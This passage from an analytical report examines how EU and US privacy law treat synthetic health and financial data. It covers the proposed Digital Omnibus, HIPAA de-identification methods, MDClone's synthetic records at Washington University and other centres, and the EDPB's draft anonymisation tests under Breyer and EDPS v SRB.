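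That last point seems right, but it doesn't show that the balancing test is gone. The two readings differ on whether the article only names a ground that developers may try to use or also sets out how regulators should normally strike the balance. If it only names a ground, a company that trained on private messages could still lose, because the users' interests might outweigh its own. If courts take it as a sign that the legislature wants AI development to have priority, the test could become a formality. A court would probably have to decide. Schrems's prediction that the largest American companies would gain most doesn't depend on the answer, since they already hold the most data.

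White quotes Thomas Byrne, an Irish minister, who said that the package would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation." His colleague Helen McEntee said that it would help businesses operate across Europe while keeping high standards of privacy. The legal uncertainty that Cornelißen describes lends some support to this, because a small company can't easily afford to find out in court whether its training was lawful. But Lokke Moerel, of the law firm Morrison & Foerster, argued that the Commission's original version created more problems than it simplified.

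According to noyb, Germany supported the AI provision, but Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position as a whole. The two accounts are compatible because Germany's reported complaints were about trade secrets, cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment.

The text can't become law until Parliament has adopted its own position and negotiated with the Council. Parliament had no position in late October, as Rijo (2026) noted in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, and Rudl expects one in February 2027. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. noyb's *Ranking* (2026) scored them by their effect on privacy and found the centre-right European People's Party the most inclined to weaken it, while the Socialists, the Greens and the Left scored clearly positive. Judging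 by these scores, the AI article seems likely to divide Parliament, though noyb marked the amendments against its own view of what privacy requires.

If the Council's text became law unchanged, the bank would gain more than the hospital. It could rely on legitimate interests with less doubt, and it would have less reason to accept the lower accuracy of synthetic account histories. It would still have to answer access requests, handle objections, and follow the rules on transfers and purpose limitation, so a synthetic table would keep some of its appeal for sharing.

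The AI article would help the hospital much less. Cornelißen explains that, for health data and other sensitive data, the Council's exception covers only what gets into training data incidentally and remains there. A developer that finds such data must delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The hospital would be training on patient files on purpose, so it would still need one of the existing exemptions.

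The new Article 25a in the Council's text may matter more for synthetic data. It treats pseudonymised data as non-personal for a third party who can't identify the people behind the codes, though the data becomes personal again if that party passes it to someone who can. An AI company could then receive the hospital's real records with the names replaced by codes and treat them much like an anonymous synthetic table. Such records could compete directly with synthetic data because they don't contain a generator's mistakes. The hospital would still need a legal ground for sharing them, and a company working on the hospital's instructions would remain under the GDPR. The change may also be smaller than it looks, because the Court of Justice had already accepted in *EDPS v SRB* that coded data can be anonymous for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone.

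The European Health Data Space, a regulation the EU adopted in 2025, will also let researchers and companies apply to a public body for access to health records, including for training AI. They will have to work on the records in a secure environment that the records do not leave. The rules for most kinds of data apply from March 2029. Applicants will get anonymised data by default, and pseudonymised records only if they show that anonymised data would not serve their purpose.

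## What HIPAA restricts, and how hospitals use synthetic records instead

American law protects health records mainly through HIPAA, which binds far fewer organisations than the GDPR does. Its Privacy Rule, enforced by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), applies to health insurers, clearinghouses that convert billing data between formats, and health care providers that send claims electronically, as nearly all hospitals do. It also applies to their business associates, which are contractors that handle patient records for them, such as a cloud host or a company that trains a model on a hospital's behalf. The rule covers protected health information (PHI), meaning anything about a person's health, care or payment for care that identifies them or could reasonably be used to identify them.

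HIPAA can therefore protect a fact in one place and not in another. A diagnosis in a hospital's file is PHI. If the patient types it into a fitness app that has no contract with the hospital, HIPAA does not cover the app's copy, and the limits come from consumer protection law, state statutes and the app maker's promises. A bank's account histories fall under a financial privacy statute, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, even if they show payments to a clinic. The argument for synthetic data starts from the premise that the law restricts training on personal records. That premise holds for American hospitals but is much weaker for American companies in general.

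### When a hospital may use real records

HIPAA lets a hospital use protected health information without patients' permission for treatment, payment and "health care operations", which include quality improvement. A hospital that wants to predict readmissions can probably train a model on its own files as quality improvement, if it uses no more information than the task needs. This is much easier than under the GDPR.

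Stricter rules apply if the hospital wants to do research, which HIPAA defines as systematic investigation meant to produce general knowledge, or to sell the files, which nearly always requires the patients' written authorisation. Researchers can ask patients to sign an authorisation, but this is seldom practical with 50,000 former patients, so they usually ask for a waiver from an institutional review board (IRB), the committee that reviews research on people, or from a similar privacy board. The board may grant one if the project poses no more than minimal risk to privacy and the researchers could not practicably do the work without the waiver or without PHI. To show that the risk is minimal, they need a plan to protect the identifiers, a plan to destroy them as soon as possible, and a written assurance that they will not reuse the records for other purposes.

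A hospital can also share a limited data set, which is still PHI, without authorisation or a waiver. The data set leaves out names, street addresses, record numbers and other direct identifiers but can include full dates, towns and five-digit ZIP codes. The recipient may use it only for research, public health or health care operations, and must sign an agreement not to identify or contact anyone in it.

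### Safe Harbor

According to HHS, the Privacy Rule does not restrict how anyone uses or discloses de-identified data, so the second premise of the argument holds for HIPAA as well. The regulation, at 45 CFR 164.514, gives hospitals two ways to de-identify records, Safe Harbor and Expert Determination.

Safe Harbor is a checklist. The hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier belonging to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers or household members, and must have no actual knowledge that somebody could still identify the patient from what remains. Here is what it does to the record of an invented patient with heart failure:

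| Item | Hospital's record | After Safe Harbor |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Rosa Delgado | removed |
| Record number | 482917 | removed |
| Date of birth | 14 February 1933 | 90 or older |
| Sex | F | F |
| ZIP code | 03601 | 000 |
| Diagnosis | heart failure | heart failure |
| Admitted | 3 March 2025 | 2025 |
| Blood sodium | 128 on 3 March, 131 on 5 March, 134 on 8 March | 128, 131 and 134, all in 2025 |
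| Pacemaker serial number | PX-20731 | removed |
| Discharged | 9 March 2025 | 2025 |
| Readmitted | 21 March 2025 | 2025 |
| Note | former president of the state university, lives with her son David | lives with her son |

Most patients would keep the first three digits of their ZIP code, but Rosa loses hers because 036 is one of 17 prefixes that HHS lists as covering 20,000 people or fewer in the 2000 census. The list of identifiers doesn't mention her old job by name, but HHS uses almost the same example to explain actual knowledge. A hospital that knows a record describes a former university president must recognize that people could identify her.

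The stripped record no longer shows what the readmission model is supposed to predict. Rosa came back after 12 days, but the record shows only that she was in hospital twice in 2025. The hospital can calculate the interval before it deletes the dates, since "12 days" is not a date, but it then has to do the same for every other interval a researcher might want, such as how fast her sodium recovered. The record also loses the season of her admission, which matters for a disease that winter infections make worse, and any clue to how far she lives from the hospital or how poor her neighbourhood is. Philip Payne, the chief data scientist at Washington University School of Medicine in St. Louis, complains in MDClone's *Three Pilot Projects Ensure Synthetic Data Accuracy and Maintained Patient Privacy* that traditional de-identification can remove critical data elements in this way.

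Safe Harbor also allows some details that could identify a patient. The six-patient table at the start of this report has no names, dates or addresses. Its real rows would pass the checklist, even the one for the only man with Fabry disease, unless the clinic had actual knowledge that somebody could recognise him or his diagnosis counted as a "unique identifying characteristic", the catch-all at the end of the list. HHS sets a fairly high bar for actual knowledge. A hospital does not have it merely because its staff have read studies in which researchers re-identified patients from similar data.

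### Expert Determination

Under the other method, a person with suitable statistical knowledge concludes that the risk is "very small" that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient using the data alone or with other reasonably available information. The expert must document the analysis. HHS requires no particular degree or certificate. It also sets no number for "very small", because the same file may be safe with one recipient and risky with another.

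HHS guidance describes how an expert might judge whether a detail could identify a patient. The risk is higher if the detail stays the same over time, appears next to a name in a public source, and sets the person apart. A birth date meets all three conditions, whereas a blood sugar reading changes from day to day and rarely appears outside a hospital. By the estimates HHS cites, year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code together single out about 0.04% of US residents, while full date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code single out more than half. The price of public records also matters. When HHS wrote its guidance, North Carolina gave away its voter list and Wisconsin charged over $15,000, so the same patient file was riskier in North Carolina.

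An expert could therefore let the hospital keep Rosa's admission dates if it blurred her age and location enough. This makes the method more useful than Safe Harbor for training models, but it costs more and depends on the judgement of an expert the hospital usually pays. Some experts put a time limit on their certificates because computing power and public data keep growing. HHS says that data de-identified by either method still carries a very small risk of identification.

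### Where synthetic records fit

HIPAA does not mention synthetic data, though a Utah privacy law does. The main relevant federal document is HHS's 2012 *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information*, which does not have the force of law. It describes ways to reduce risk by deleting values, making them less precise, or replacing them with slightly different ones, but does not include generating records for artificial patients. HHS says experts may use other methods, however, so the guidance does not rule out synthetic data.

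A hospital can argue that synthetic records pass Safe Harbor because its list covers identifiers of real people. A synthetic row might show an admission on 3 March 2025 from ZIP code 03601, and if no such patient exists, the date and ZIP code belong to nobody. The hospital could then release details that it would have had to delete from Rosa's row. The argument fails for any row that reproduces a real patient's details. A cautious hospital could remove the dates and ZIP codes from the synthetic table too, but it would lose most of the advantage.

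Expert Determination gives synthetic data a stronger legal basis. The expert can treat the synthetic table like any other release, test whether it contains near-copies of real patients' records or reveals facts about unusual patients, and document the result for the hospital to show HHS. The quality of that finding depends on the tests, and the regulation does not specify which ones to run.

Some hospitals go further and treat synthetic records as data that was never PHI. HHS offers some support for this by explaining that an insurer's report of its members' average age is not PHI, although the insurer calculated it from individual records. A synthetic table is also a product of many records, but it contains far more detail than an average. If it still counts as information about the source patients, the regulation allows a hospital to determine that it is not identifiable "only if" the hospital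 uses one of the two methods.

Making the table is legally much simpler than in Europe. Section 164.502(d) lets a covered entity use PHI to create de-identified information, or give PHI to a business associate to do so if their contract allows it. The hospital needs no consent, waiver or separate legal ground, even if the de-identified data is entirely for someone else's use, so the main objection under the GDPR does not apply. HHS's rationale is that de-identification lowers the risk to patients and supports research and policy work. A US hospital that could not give its files to an AI company may therefore train a generator on them and hand over the output, but if the output is not actually de-identified, the hospital has disclosed PHI.

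### The separate rules on research

Washington University and other centres say that their researchers can use synthetic records without ethics review. That claim is mostly about the Common Rule, not HIPAA. The Common Rule protects people who take part in research that federal agencies fund or conduct, and many universities apply it to their other research too. It is easy to confuse with HIPAA because the same board often handles both.

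| | HIPAA Privacy Rule | Common Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Insurers, clearinghouses, most providers and their contractors | Institutions doing research that a federal agency funds or conducts |
| What it covers | PHI, whatever the purpose | Research on living people, or on identifiable private information about them |
| What the board decides | Whether researchers may use PHI without patients' authorisation | Whether the study is ethical, and whether it needs consent |
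| What falls outside | Data de-identified by either method | Data from which researchers cannot readily tell who the people are |

Researchers who receive a limited data set may be unable to tell whose records they have, in which case the Common Rule may not apply. HIPAA still does, and they still have to sign a data use agreement. The World Health Organization's guidance on ethics review, *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026), confirms that studies of de-identified health records fall outside the Common Rule. Properly de-identified synthetic records are therefore exempt from both HIPAA and the Common Rule, which is a large part of their appeal to hospitals.

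### Synthetic records at Washington University

Washington University has used software from the Israeli company MDClone since about 2020. In InformationWeek's *How Synthetic Data Accelerates Coronavirus Research*, Payne called the older way of getting patient data "quite cumbersome and not particularly timely". Researchers waited weeks or months for approval, and might have to request more data whenever an analysis raised a new question.

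The system holds real records in what the university calls a data lake. According to *Spot the difference* (Foraker, Yu and colleagues, 2020), a researcher uses a query tool to choose a group of patients, such as men who died after a diagnosis of prostate cancer before the age of 50, and then picks the columns to study. The software sorts the real patients into groups of similar people, builds a statistical model of each group and draws new patients from the models. It also produces a report comparing the synthetic and real versions of every column. The researcher downloads the synthetic table and never sees the real one.

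The software deliberately leaves out patients who are too unusual to model as part of a group. In a test on 410 injured children in intensive care, it generated 401 synthetic patients. The median stay was the same in both groups, but the longest fell from 73.3 days to 34.3. Leaving out unusual patients protects the people who are easiest to recognise, but it also removes the hardest cases, which may be the ones doctors most want to study.

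The same study also tested models for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, six hours before it began. The data had 169 columns and covered 643 patients who developed sepsis and 1,286 who did not. The researchers trained one model on real patient records and another on synthetic ones, then tested both on real records. On a common accuracy score, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the real-data model got 0.887 and the synthetic-data model 0.892. The synthetic-data model caught slightly fewer of the patients who later developed sepsis, 65.4% against 67.7%.

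The results are encouraging but have some weaknesses. The researchers appear to have generated the synthetic patients from the full table, including the real patients they later used for testing, which would make the synthetic-data model look slightly better than it is. They also treated the lack of a statistically significant difference as evidence that the two kinds of data agree, but small samples can hide real differences. MDClone staff were among the study's authors.

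The bigger gap for the legal argument is that Foraker and colleagues tested whether the synthetic data was useful but did not try to identify anyone from it. They stated that synthetic data of this kind shares no mutual information with the source records, and that this makes re-identification impossible. That can't be right in the statistical sense, because two tables with no mutual information are independent, and an independent table could not reproduce the hospital's patterns of sepsis. They may have meant that no synthetic patient stands for a particular real one. Khaled El Emam, a medical AI researcher at the Children's Hospital of Eastern Ontario (CHEO), describes synthetic data that way in HDRN Canada's *The case for synthetic data*. But a generator can produce a row that matches a real patient without any such link, as the naive Bayes generator did with the clinic's Fabry patient.

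Users take about an hour of training and sign a data use agreement. They can then download synthetic data in minutes or hours, Foraker told Strait (2021) in *Synthetic data mimics real health-care data without patient-privacy concerns*. WashU's *Levels of MDClone Data Accessibility and Pricing*, updated in August 2025, lists synthetic data as free. Getting the limited data set behind it requires IRB approval, then typically takes one to three weeks and costs about $150 in staff time. Adding scans or doctors' notes takes seven to ten weeks and costs between $750 and $1,500.

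WashU also sets no limit on how many queries a researcher can run or how many synthetic tables they can download, which is convenient for research but creates a privacy risk. HHS tells experts who approve several versions of a dataset to make sure that nobody can combine them to identify a patient. Foraker and colleagues recognised one form of this problem, in which a user compares the number of patients who meet two slightly different criteria and works out who makes up the difference. MDClone's software blurs the counts to prevent this. In a third test, on chlamydia cases, every synthetic yearly total was a multiple of 25. For example, 456 real cases in one year became 475, and 541 in another became 525. The study did not test whether blurred counts are enough to stop a determined user.

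Researchers have used the system for more than practice runs. Jacob Greenberg, a neurosurgery resident, used it to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of neck surgery, and found that synthetic records did about as well as real ones. A national COVID-19 project created a synthetic dataset from the records of 13 million patients at 72 institutions. *Synthetic data mimics real patient data, accurately models COVID-19 pandemic* (Strait, 2022) reports that the synthetic version reproduced the course of the pandemic well in places that tested many people and less well in small samples, and that it deliberately left out sparsely populated areas.

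Opinions on how far to trust the results have varied even within the university. Foraker told Strait in 2021 that users should run their own validation studies, and suggested using synthetic data to get preliminary results before requesting the real data. But she said in Healthcare Innovation's *Washington University Informatics Researchers Describe Value of Synthetic Data* that she and others had also published papers using synthetic data without checking the findings against the original data, because earlier comparisons had shown that at least some kinds of analysis should agree between the two.

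### Four centres and their reasons

In September 2025 *Nature* reported that some medical centres let researchers use synthetic data made from patient records without permission from their ethics boards. Slashdot's *AI-generated Medical Data Can Sidestep Usual Ethics Review, Universities Say* (2025), which reproduced the opening of the report, lists WashU, CHEO and the Ottawa Hospital, both in Ottawa, and the Humanitas research hospital in Milan. The centres have decided, for differing reasons, that this whole class of study does not need to go to the board. People often call these decisions waivers, but under the HIPAA waivers described above, a board reviews a particular study and agrees that it can go ahead without patients' authorisation.

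WashU's *MDClone* states that synthetic data contains no PHI, so using it is not human subjects research and needs neither IRB nor HIPAA approval. This treats two separate rules as one. The absence of PHI settles the HIPAA question, but the test under the Common Rule is whether researchers can readily identify the people behind the data. In practice the two tests will usually give the same answer, and both depend on the synthetic records being as anonymous as the university believes.

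CHEO works under Canada's national policy on research ethics and Ontario's health privacy act. The CHEO Research Ethics Board's *Research Ethics Guidance* (2025) exempts studies that rely only on anonymous information, as long as the researchers do not produce identifiable information by linking datasets or publishing results. Anonymous information never had identifiers, like the answers to an unsigned survey, while anonymised information had identifiers that were permanently removed. The exemption covers only anonymous information, so by this wording a study of real records with the names removed would still go to the board.

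Synthetic records are therefore more valuable to a Canadian researcher than to an American one, but it isn't obvious which category they belong in. They resemble the unsigned survey because no synthetic patient ever had a name. But the generator learned from files that did have names, and the policy was written for surveys, not generators. Under either label, CHEO's definitions require the risk of identification to be low or very low. CHEO's *Synthetic Data* page describes rigorous privacy assessments to keep the risk of re-identification minimal, so the hospital does not rely on the label alone.

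The Ottawa Hospital is subject to the same provincial act and also uses MDClone, but its public reasons for doing so are more practical than legal. MDClone's *200+ Users Engaged in Data in Less than 6 Months* quotes Deanna Rothwell, the hospital's director of analytics, as saying that complex requests could take many months because staff had to wait for ethics approvals, sharing agreements and the analysts' own queue. Synthetic data removes some of these steps and shortens the others. This is a vendor's account of its customer, but hospital researchers often complain about such delays.

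Humanitas explains its use of synthetic data in terms of privacy. Humanitas University's *Synthetic data and ‘avatar’ patients to accelerate clinical research in haematology* describes virtual patients who no longer have any connection to real ones, because the generator copies relationships within a group rather than individuals. The hospital hopes some trials will need to recruit only one group of patients and can compare it with a synthetic group. Because Humanitas is in Italy, the GDPR applies to training the generator, even though the hospital can skip ethics review for the synthetic records.

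Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles also offers synthetic patient data for research and teaching without lengthy approvals, according to *Cedars-Sinai embraces synthetic data for faster research* in Becker's Hospital Review.

### Objections to skipping review

Ethics boards do more than protect privacy, and some critics worry about harm to groups. WHO points out that research on fully anonymised data can still stigmatise people who share a trait, or give insurers a reason to charge them more. For example, a WashU team used synthetic records to map chlamydia rates by ZIP code for a planned public dashboard, so that health workers and community groups could see where to act. A neighbourhood shown with a high infection rate could be harmed even if no patient could be identified. WHO suggests that studies exempt from ethics review may still need other oversight, such as by the committees that control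 access to datasets.

This objection is sound, but it applies equally to de-identified real records, which American researchers have long been able to study without IRB review. An American board might not have stopped the harm anyway. Under the Common Rule, boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy, as research risks. Synthetic data widens this gap in oversight by making such studies quicker and more numerous, but sending every synthetic study to an IRB would not close it.

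Another objection is that models built on synthetic patients may not work on real ones. Koul, Duran and Hernandez-Boussard use the term "synthetic trust" for unwarranted confidence in models whose artificial training data does not preserve clinical validity or the make-up of the real population. MDClone's treatment of outliers shows how this could happen, since a model trained without any very long intensive care stays may do badly with patients who are headed for one. The usual reply is to test a model on real patients before relying on it. At the Ottawa Hospital, University of Waterloo's *Setting standards and unlocking the potential of synthetic data in health research* reports, outside researchers use synthetic records to train a model to predict how well a drug will work, and the hospital's own team then tests it on real ones. This division of labour seems right because the researchers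 can work quickly without seeing a patient's file, and the final check still uses real data. That check is easy to skip, though, and some researchers have published papers based on synthetic data alone.

The most serious objection concerns leakage, because all four centres' decisions depend on the claim that their synthetic records reveal nothing about particular patients. If some records do, the research involved identifiable people and the exemption did not apply. No board will have checked, because the exemption removes the need for board review. WHO describes a similar gap in a study of how users' moods changed when Facebook altered their news feeds. Cornell University's board did not review the study because the university's researcher was analysing data that Facebook had already collected. With synthetic data, one team trains the generator and another analyses the output, and each can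 reasonably believe that the other is responsible for the ethical questions.

Defenders of the exemption can answer that ethics boards are poorly equipped to find leaks. WHO doubts that the boards can judge whether a dataset is at risk of re-identification. A statistician who tries to extract patient information from the synthetic table before its release would be more useful than a committee reading a study proposal, and HIPAA already has a procedure for this, called Expert Determination. The hospital could have an expert examine the generator and the range of queries it allows once, then let researchers work freely within those limits. In its public explanations, WashU relies on the design of the software, the removal of outliers and the agreement that users sign, and does not mention an expert's finding that the risk is very small.

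## The legal test of identifiability

An American hospital can use HIPAA's checklist or an expert's finding to show that a table is de-identified, but the GDPR offers neither option. The third premise of the argument holds in Europe only if synthetic records meet the general standard in Recital 26. Under the wording in activeMind.legal's *Recital 26*, an assessor has to consider every means, "such as singling out", that the controller or another person is reasonably likely to use to identify somebody, directly or indirectly. Cost, time and available technology all affect whether a means is reasonably likely to be used.

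In its draft guidelines on anonymisation, the EDPB splits the test into two questions: whether the information relates to a person, and whether that person is identified or identifiable. If the answer to either is no, the data is anonymous.

Information can relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect. A medical record relates to the patient through its content. A car's service record relates to the mechanic through its purpose when the garage uses it to judge the mechanic's productivity. Location data that a taxi firm collects to plan routes can relate to its drivers through its effect, because it also shows when each driver takes a break.

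Whether data relates to a person matters more for synthetic data than for ordinary anonymised files. A patient file without names still plainly relates to patients, so any argument is about whether someone can identify them. A synthetic row appears to describe nobody, but the EDPB says that information can relate to a person even if it takes some processing to reveal the link, and it applies this to statistics about groups. A synthetic table therefore relates to a real patient if somebody can work out a fact about that patient from it.

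Identifying a person means distinguishing them from others in a given context, in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. This doesn't require a name. In the EDPB's example, many people on a street wear black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one is doing both, so "the person in the suit with the dog" identifies that person. Data can be anonymous even if some chance of identification remains, but that chance must be insignificant in reality.

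### Whose means count: Breyer

In 2016, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had to decide how far information held by others counts when judging whether a person is identifiable. Patrick Breyer had visited websites run by German federal institutions, most of which logged each visitor's IP address, the number assigned to a device on the internet. His address was dynamic, so it changed with every new connection. The website operators could not identify him from it, but his internet provider could.

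German lawyers disagreed about whether this made the address personal data. On the "objective" view, it was personal data for everybody, because somebody could identify the person behind it. On the "relative" view, it was personal data only for a holder who could identify that person without disproportionate effort.

In *Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016), the Court held that information can be personal data even if no single holder has everything needed to identify the person. The test was whether the website operators were reasonably likely to combine the IP address with the internet provider's records. They would not be reasonably likely to do so if the law prohibited it, or if it took so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification was insignificant. German law did not let the provider give the operators the name directly, but after a cyberattack the operators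 could apparently go to the authorities, who could obtain it from the provider. Breyer's address was therefore personal data for the operators as well, subject to the German court's checks.

A company that receives a synthetic table is in a similar position to those website operators. It can't claim the table is anonymous just because its own staff see no names. It has to consider what it could find out from others, including through legal means it has never used.

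### One file, two answers: EDPS v SRB

*Breyer* left open whether coded data is always personal as long as someone has the key. The CJEU answered that question on 4 September 2025 in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (*EDPS v SRB*), a case about coded comments.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, took control of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017. It later invited the bank's shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation, and passed 1,104 of their comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Each comment carried a random code, and only the SRB could match the codes to the writers. After some of the writers complained, the European Data Protection Supervisor found that the SRB should have told them about the transfer to Deloitte. On appeal, the Supervisor argued that coded data remains personal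 data for everyone as long as the key exists. The EDPB intervened on the Supervisor's side and warned that otherwise organisations could share and publish coded data without any restriction under the GDPR.

The Court rejected that argument. Coded comments were still personal data for the SRB, which had the key, but they might not be for Deloitte if it could not undo the coding and the coding also prevented it from identifying the commenters in other ways, such as by checking the comments against other sources. The Court did not decide whether Deloitte met these conditions. The SRB still lost the appeal because its duty to name recipients did not depend on whether Deloitte could identify the commenters. The Court sent the rest of the case back to the lower court.

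The Court also limited how far a recipient can rely on its own inability to identify people. If it can't be ruled out that a later recipient has reasonable means of identifying them, the data is personal for the transfer to that later recipient and for that recipient's use of it. Under earlier case law, the data can also become personal, indirectly, for the organisation that passes it on.

The rows of a synthetic table have no code attached, but the hospital can use its source records much like a key to see which patient a suspicious row resembles. A start-up that receives only the table has no such key. The table may still stop being anonymous if the start-up posts it online, where patients' neighbours can read it.

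### The EDPB's draft and its two approaches

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026*, adopted on 7 July 2026, set out a procedure for applying this case law. They replace a 2014 opinion by the EDPB's predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party. According to Slaughter and May's *Anonymous to whom*, that opinion judged risk by reference to the controller "or any other person" and required the controller to eliminate all means of re-identification. Under the draft, the controller should consider each relevant organisation or person separately.

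The EDPB took comments on its draft until 30 October and promised to publish them, but neither the comments nor a final version had appeared by early December. An event the EDPB held before writing the draft gives some idea of what respondents may want. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation* (2026) reports 115 participants from companies, campaign groups, universities, law firms and public bodies. According to the EDPB (2026), some asked it to reconsider treating singling out as identification, while others insisted that it should count because advertisers can target a person without knowing their name.

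Under the draft, a controller first determines for whom the data is meant to be anonymous. A hospital that sends patient records to an independent research institute considers whether the institute can identify the patients. If the hospital instead hires a firm to analyse the records on its behalf, the records are personal data for the firm too, because the test then depends on the hospital's ability to identify patients.

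The controller can then choose between two approaches. In the contextual approach, it considers each relevant party's access to the data, other information and resources. This follows the legal standard most closely, but it is difficult, and a controller that overlooks a party's capabilities may wrongly conclude that the data is anonymous. In the simplified approach, the controller checks whether anyone at all could identify a person, regardless of the differences between parties. This treats some anonymous data as personal, so a complainant can't prove that a company is processing personal data just by showing that the data fails this test. The EDPB suggests starting with the simplified approach and moving to the contextual one if the data fails.

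Depending on the circumstances, controllers may need to consider whether rogue employees, investigative journalists, friends and neighbours, intelligence agencies or cybercriminals could identify people. The EDPB warns controllers not to dismiss a risk because nobody seems motivated to identify people, since motives change and identification can happen by accident. It also expects AI agents to make attacks cheaper. The Substack newsletter digidata, in *Anonymisation After SRB*, objects that this list encourages controllers to plan for the worst case, even though the EDPB says they need not consider every party every time. The objection seems fair for a small hospital, which has no obvious way to estimate what a foreign intelligence agency could do.

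A legal ban on re-identification carries considerable weight in the test, unless there is evidence that people would break it. A contractual ban carries much less, because the parties can change or ignore it. The user agreement that Washington University relies on for its synthetic records would therefore do little by itself to make them anonymous in Europe. The EDPB accepts that contracts can support technical measures, but digidata argues that it still undervalues arrangements that combine contracts with audits, logging and restricted access.

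The EDPB's position on contracts became harder to read in May 2026, when it commented on a plan to make Google share search data with competitors under the EU's Digital Markets Act. Rijo (2026) reports in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says* that the board accepted contract-backed anonymisation for click data it considered highly unique. Talus (2026), the board's chair, writes in the letter that the comments are "highly contextual" and might not be sufficient in other cases. A vendor of synthetic data would therefore be unwise to cite the letter, although it does show that the board can accept contracts when a regulator supervises the whole scheme.

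### Record isolation, linkage and inference

Both approaches use the same three criteria. Data that meets all of them can safely be treated as anonymous.

*No Record Isolation* means that no unique combination of values relates to a single person. Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation* (2026) gives the example of a staff file without names in which only one part-time director works in the legal department within a given salary band. Unique combinations become more likely as a table gains columns. The criterion is awkward to apply to synthetic data because almost every row in a wide synthetic table is unique, but a unique row may not relate to anybody. The hospital therefore learns little from counting unique rows and has to find out which rows correspond to real patients.

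Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) explains that *No Linkage* means nobody can link a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to one about the same person in another dataset. If a retailer removes its customers' names but keeps their postcodes, purchase dates and product types, a partner whose loyalty scheme holds the same details alongside names might be able to match the records. The EDPB cautions that small inaccuracies may not prevent such matches, because matching methods can tolerate errors. A generator that only shifts a patient's age by a year or two therefore does not reliably prevent linkage.

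*No Inference* means that nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" conclusion about a person from the data. Suppose a company publishes the total pay of its six engineers, €550,000, and an internal report gives the total for the five who work in product engineering as €480,000. Anyone with both figures can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. This criterion applies to aggregate data as well as tables of individuals, so it covers leaks that the other criteria could miss.

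Failing one criterion does not by itself make the data personal, and digidata treats the criteria as warning signs. The controller then has to check whether somebody could use the isolated record, the link or the inference to single out a real person.

### What makes an inference specific and meaningful

People use data to draw conclusions, so if every inference counted, no useful data would be anonymous. The EDPB therefore counts only inferences that are both specific and meaningful. An inference is specific if it concerns a single identified or identifiable person. It is meaningful if it is liable to affect that person's rights and interests, relies on the data under test, and is not available from general knowledge or from data about the population at large.

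In the EDPB's simplest example, someone uses the statement that green is a popular colour to infer that Connor likes green. That inference is about Connor, but it comes from information about people in general, so the statement stays anonymous.

Harder cases need a test of whether a conclusion relies on one person's record. If possible, the controller traces how someone would reach the conclusion. If the process is too opaque for that, as it often is with AI, the controller can compare two outputs. It applies the anonymisation process A to the original dataset D, then to D′, the same dataset with everything relating to John Smith removed. For synthetic data, A means training the generator and sampling from it. An inference about John Smith that works equally well from A(D) and A(D′) comes from what the data shows about people like him, while one that works only from A(D) comes from his record.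 This is close to the comparison behind differential privacy.

The six-patient clinic and its naive Bayes generator show how the test works. A colleague of patient 6 knows that he is over 50 and has Fabry disease, and wants to know whether he was in hospital last year. Every synthetic Fabry patient was, so the colleague concludes that he was too. Without his record, the generator would produce no Fabry patients, and the colleague could look only at synthetic men of 50 or over, all of whom would have heart failure and half of whom would have been in hospital.

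| Inference | Output made with the person's record | Output made without it |
|---|---|---|
| Patient 1, who is under 50, has asthma | 100% | 100% |
| Patient 6, a man over 50 with Fabry disease, was in hospital | 100% | 50% |

The conclusion about patient 1 is as certain as the one about patient 6, but it would hold without her record because the other young patients also have asthma. The conclusion about patient 6 depends on his record, so it fails the criterion. It would pass only if the colleague could have learned the same thing elsewhere, for example from a textbook reporting that nearly all men his age with the disease go into hospital every year.

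This test is laborious to run on a real generator because generators are random. Even two tables made from the same records differ, so the hospital would have to generate each version many times to separate the patient's influence from chance. Doing that for all 50,000 patients would be impractical, so the hospital would probably test the most unusual ones. Only someone with the source records can run the comparison. A controller that has deleted them can still argue that an inference did not rely on the data by showing that it could have come from general knowledge or population data.

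The draft sets no numerical limit on how far apart the two results may be. A footnote refers to a significantly different belief, one "on which an action could turn". Going from 50% to 100% certainty would surely qualify, but it is less clear whether going from 50% to 56% would. digidata considers the draft a good guide to the law but a poor engineering standard, and the lack of a numerical limit supports that criticism.

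In paragraph 82, the EDPB explains that synthetic data, like AI models, represents correlations in the original information rather than the information itself. Someone who already knows facts about a person can query the data or model to infer new ones, and if the result is specific and meaningful, the data fails No Inference. Stephenson Harwood reads this as a warning to organisations that treat such outputs as inherently anonymous. digidata adds that synthetic data should not count as personal merely because its generator learned from personal data. Both readings require testing each synthetic table individually.

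The paragraph describes a generator that works as its makers intend. If a generator has memorised a patient's record and repeats it, the output contains the original information, and the table may fail the other two criteria as well.

### One exposed person is enough

Under paragraph 36 of the draft, a dataset is anonymous only if the chance of identification is insignificant for every person in it, though the protection need not be equal for all. A synthetic table that protects 49,990 of a hospital's 50,000 patients is therefore not anonymous. If a few people remain identifiable, the holder must treat the whole dataset as containing personal data, unless it handles the exposed part separately. An average privacy score cannot show that a table is anonymous, because the average can be good even when ten patients are badly exposed.

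The exposed part is hard to separate from the rest of a synthetic dataset. The hospital could delete those ten rows from an ordinary table, but their influence on a synthetic table may be spread over many rows, so the hospital would probably have to retrain the generator without the ten original records.

Paragraph 87 applies the same rule to attacks. A re-identification technique can succeed even if it works against only one person in a large dataset. The result need not be perfectly accurate, but it must be reliable enough for someone to distinguish the person and treat them differently.

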